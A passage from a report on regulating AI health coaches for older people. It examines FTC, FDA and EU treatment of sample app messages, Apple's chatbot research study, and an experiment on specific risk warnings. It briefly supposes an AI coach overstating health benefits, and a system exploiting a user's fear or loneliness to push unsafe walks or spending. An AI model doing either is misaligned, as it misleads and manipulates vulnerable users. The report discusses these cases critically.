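| "This walk will prevent your next fall." | Deceptive, if it counts as marketing or another commercial practice | Unclear, because a fall may not be a "condition" | Banned only with manipulation or exploitation and likely serious harm |
| "You must be feeling lonely today." | No health benefit to prove | Probably outside device rules | Banned only with manipulation or exploitation and likely serious harm |

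The message about the heart closely resembles one of the FDA's examples of software that it does not treat as a device, which only records workouts to help people "improve or maintain good cardiovascular health". The FTC would require the company to have sound evidence about walking, but not a trial of its app. The claim "Our app supports heart health" would need evidence about the app itself. Makers of AI coaches might struggle to provide this, since adding Beebo to an exercise app made no detectable difference to people's step counts.

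Personalisation can change what even this mild message means. If Ruth had told the app that she has heart failure, she could reasonably take the message as a promise that walking will treat it. The FTC considers how the intended audience would understand a claim, but it is unclear how the agency would apply this test to a message written for one person.

The message about falls presents the benefit of a single walk as certain, whereas in the trials months of exercise prevented only some falls. To act against the company, the FTC would have to show that the message was likely to mislead reasonable readers about something important to them. It would not have to show that anyone fell. Changing "will" to "may" would not fix the claim, because the evidence would still be about long programmes, not single walks. The company might also have to warn people who are unsteady, since FTC staff expect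 advertisers to disclose significant safety risks.

The main uncertainty is whether the message counts as marketing. FTC staff define advertising broadly, as techniques that increase interest in a product or demand for it. But Ruth already has the app, and the company isn't selling the walk. The FTC could argue that the promise encourages her to keep paying, or it could rely on its general power over deceptive practices. Its case would be easier to make if the company used the same promise to attract new customers.

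The FDA would have to decide whether preventing a fall counts as preventing a disease or condition. A fall is an event, and improving general mobility is an accepted wellness aim. But if Ruth had osteoporosis, the promise would be close to a claim about preventing fractures. It is also uncertain whether one sentence written by a model can change a product's intended use. The FDA expects "user-facing claims" to stay within that use, so a coach that regularly made such promises would pose a bigger regulatory problem than one that did so once.

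Under EU law, a single exaggeration would be hard to call manipulation, and a short walk is harmless for most people. The case would be stronger against a system that learned Ruth was afraid of falling and used this fear to push her into walks that were unsafe for her. The EU's older rules against misleading commercial practices probably fit ordinary exaggeration better, because they don't require serious harm.

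The message about loneliness promises no benefit, so the FTC's evidence standard barely applies to it. If the company advertised that its app can tell how people feel, it would need evidence for that claim. The FTC might also object if the message's next line offered Ruth a paid upgrade for more companionship. The FDA might take an interest if the app claimed to detect depression.

The EU bans could apply if a system kept telling isolated older people they were lonely until they spent their savings on it. If the system inferred loneliness from the sound of Ruth's voice, Article 50 might also require the company using it to tell her about the emotion recognition. But none of these rules clearly forbids a message that is merely wrong and irritating.

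### Apple's promise about sources

A chatbot can cite sources for its health claims, and Apple promotes a new research app as doing this. In mid-November 2026, Apple launched the Apple Health AI Usage Study with OpenEvidence, whose AI tool many clinicians use. Apple says the answers use established sources such as *The New England Journal of Medicine* and link to peer-reviewed citations.

ABC News' *Apple launches an AI health chatbot as part of a research study* (2026) reports that the app will answer "only using trusted medical research". Apple makes a weaker claim in its announcement, without the word "only", and acknowledges that health tools based on language models can give incomplete or unclear answers.

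Up to 200,000 people in the United States aged 21 and over can join, with no upper age limit, but they need an iPhone 15 Pro or later. This requirement will probably exclude many older people, and those who take part may be richer or more comfortable with technology than others their age.

A citation lets Ruth or her doctor check a general claim, but it can't show that the claim applies to her. A message that promises a benefit from today's walk could cite a real trial of a year of balance training. ABC News also reports that Apple uses its own technology to put the research into plain language, and AI models often make findings sound more certain when they rewrite them.

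Participants can share data on their activity, sleep, resting heart rate and lab results to get more personal answers, but answers based on good medical sources can still be wrong about what a person did or felt. Apple promises "approachable language" but doesn't explain in its announcement how the chatbot will talk about feelings.

Apple states that the app is not meant to diagnose or treat any condition, but this disclaimer helps only if the app's answers are consistent with it. The FTC guide gives the example of an app with a promise to improve acne and a disclaimer that it was "for entertainment purposes only". FTC staff consider that disclaimer useless because it contradicts the promise. Apple has made no such promise, but its disclaimer would not excuse an answer telling Ruth that her knee would be cured.

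The study will examine how much people trust the answers, how well they understand them and what they do about their health. Results for people over 65 and comparisons of personalised with general answers would be especially useful. Apple has not said whether it will publish either.

### Warnings more specific than "AI can make mistakes"

Chatbots commonly carry a short warning that AI can make mistakes. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more specific warnings work better. Their experiment included 500 American adults recruited through Prolific. Only 24 were 65 or older, and 73% were under 45, so the results provide almost no evidence about older adults in particular.

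The comparison group of 116 people saw only the usual warning. The other 384 first read a series of cards. Each card described a risk, showed a sample health conversation and explained what was wrong with the chatbot's answer. Some cards covered the general risks of language models and others the risks of using them for health. Half of the card versions also explained how the way the models work leads to these risks. Everyone then saw the same five chatbot conversations, on subjects such as diabetes, arthritis and loneliness.

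| Average rating from 1 to 5 | Usual warning only | Risk cards |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI for health information | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use it | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The cards clearly reduced trust, and the health cards reduced it more than the general ones. Explaining how the models work made no significant difference. Zhou and colleagues had expected confidence to rise, but it fell slightly, which could be due to chance.

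Lower trust is an improvement only if people trusted the chatbot too much before. Zhou and colleagues argue that many did, because participants in the comparison group who knew least about language models trusted them most. The cards brought less-informed participants' trust closer to that of better-informed people. But the experiment didn't test whether anyone became better at telling good advice from bad. Participants with cards also spent time thinking about risks before giving their ratings, so the extra attention may explain part of the effect.

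Confidence rose only among people who knew more about AI, and it fell among those who least enjoy analytical thinking. The evidence for the first result is fairly strong (p = 0.001), although the researchers measured knowledge with just two questions. The second result (p = 0.019) would not be statistically significant after a simple correction for the number of these tests they ran.

The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to an ordinary web search for medical questions and for help with living with a condition. They had no significant effect on which people preferred for lifestyle advice, including exercise, or for emotional companionship. Companionship was the only use for which people preferred the chatbot whether or not they had seen the cards. Warnings may therefore have the least effect when an assistant offers sympathy, which is also when it is most likely to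 make assumptions about how the user feels.

Many participants concluded that they should check important information, but rarely described what they would check or how. A warning beside Ruth's message would be more useful if it told her that the research on falls tested months of balance training, and that a walk might be unsafe if she feels unsteady. But that warning would contradict the promise in the message. FTC staff advise companies to change or drop a claim when no disclosure can correct the impression it gives.
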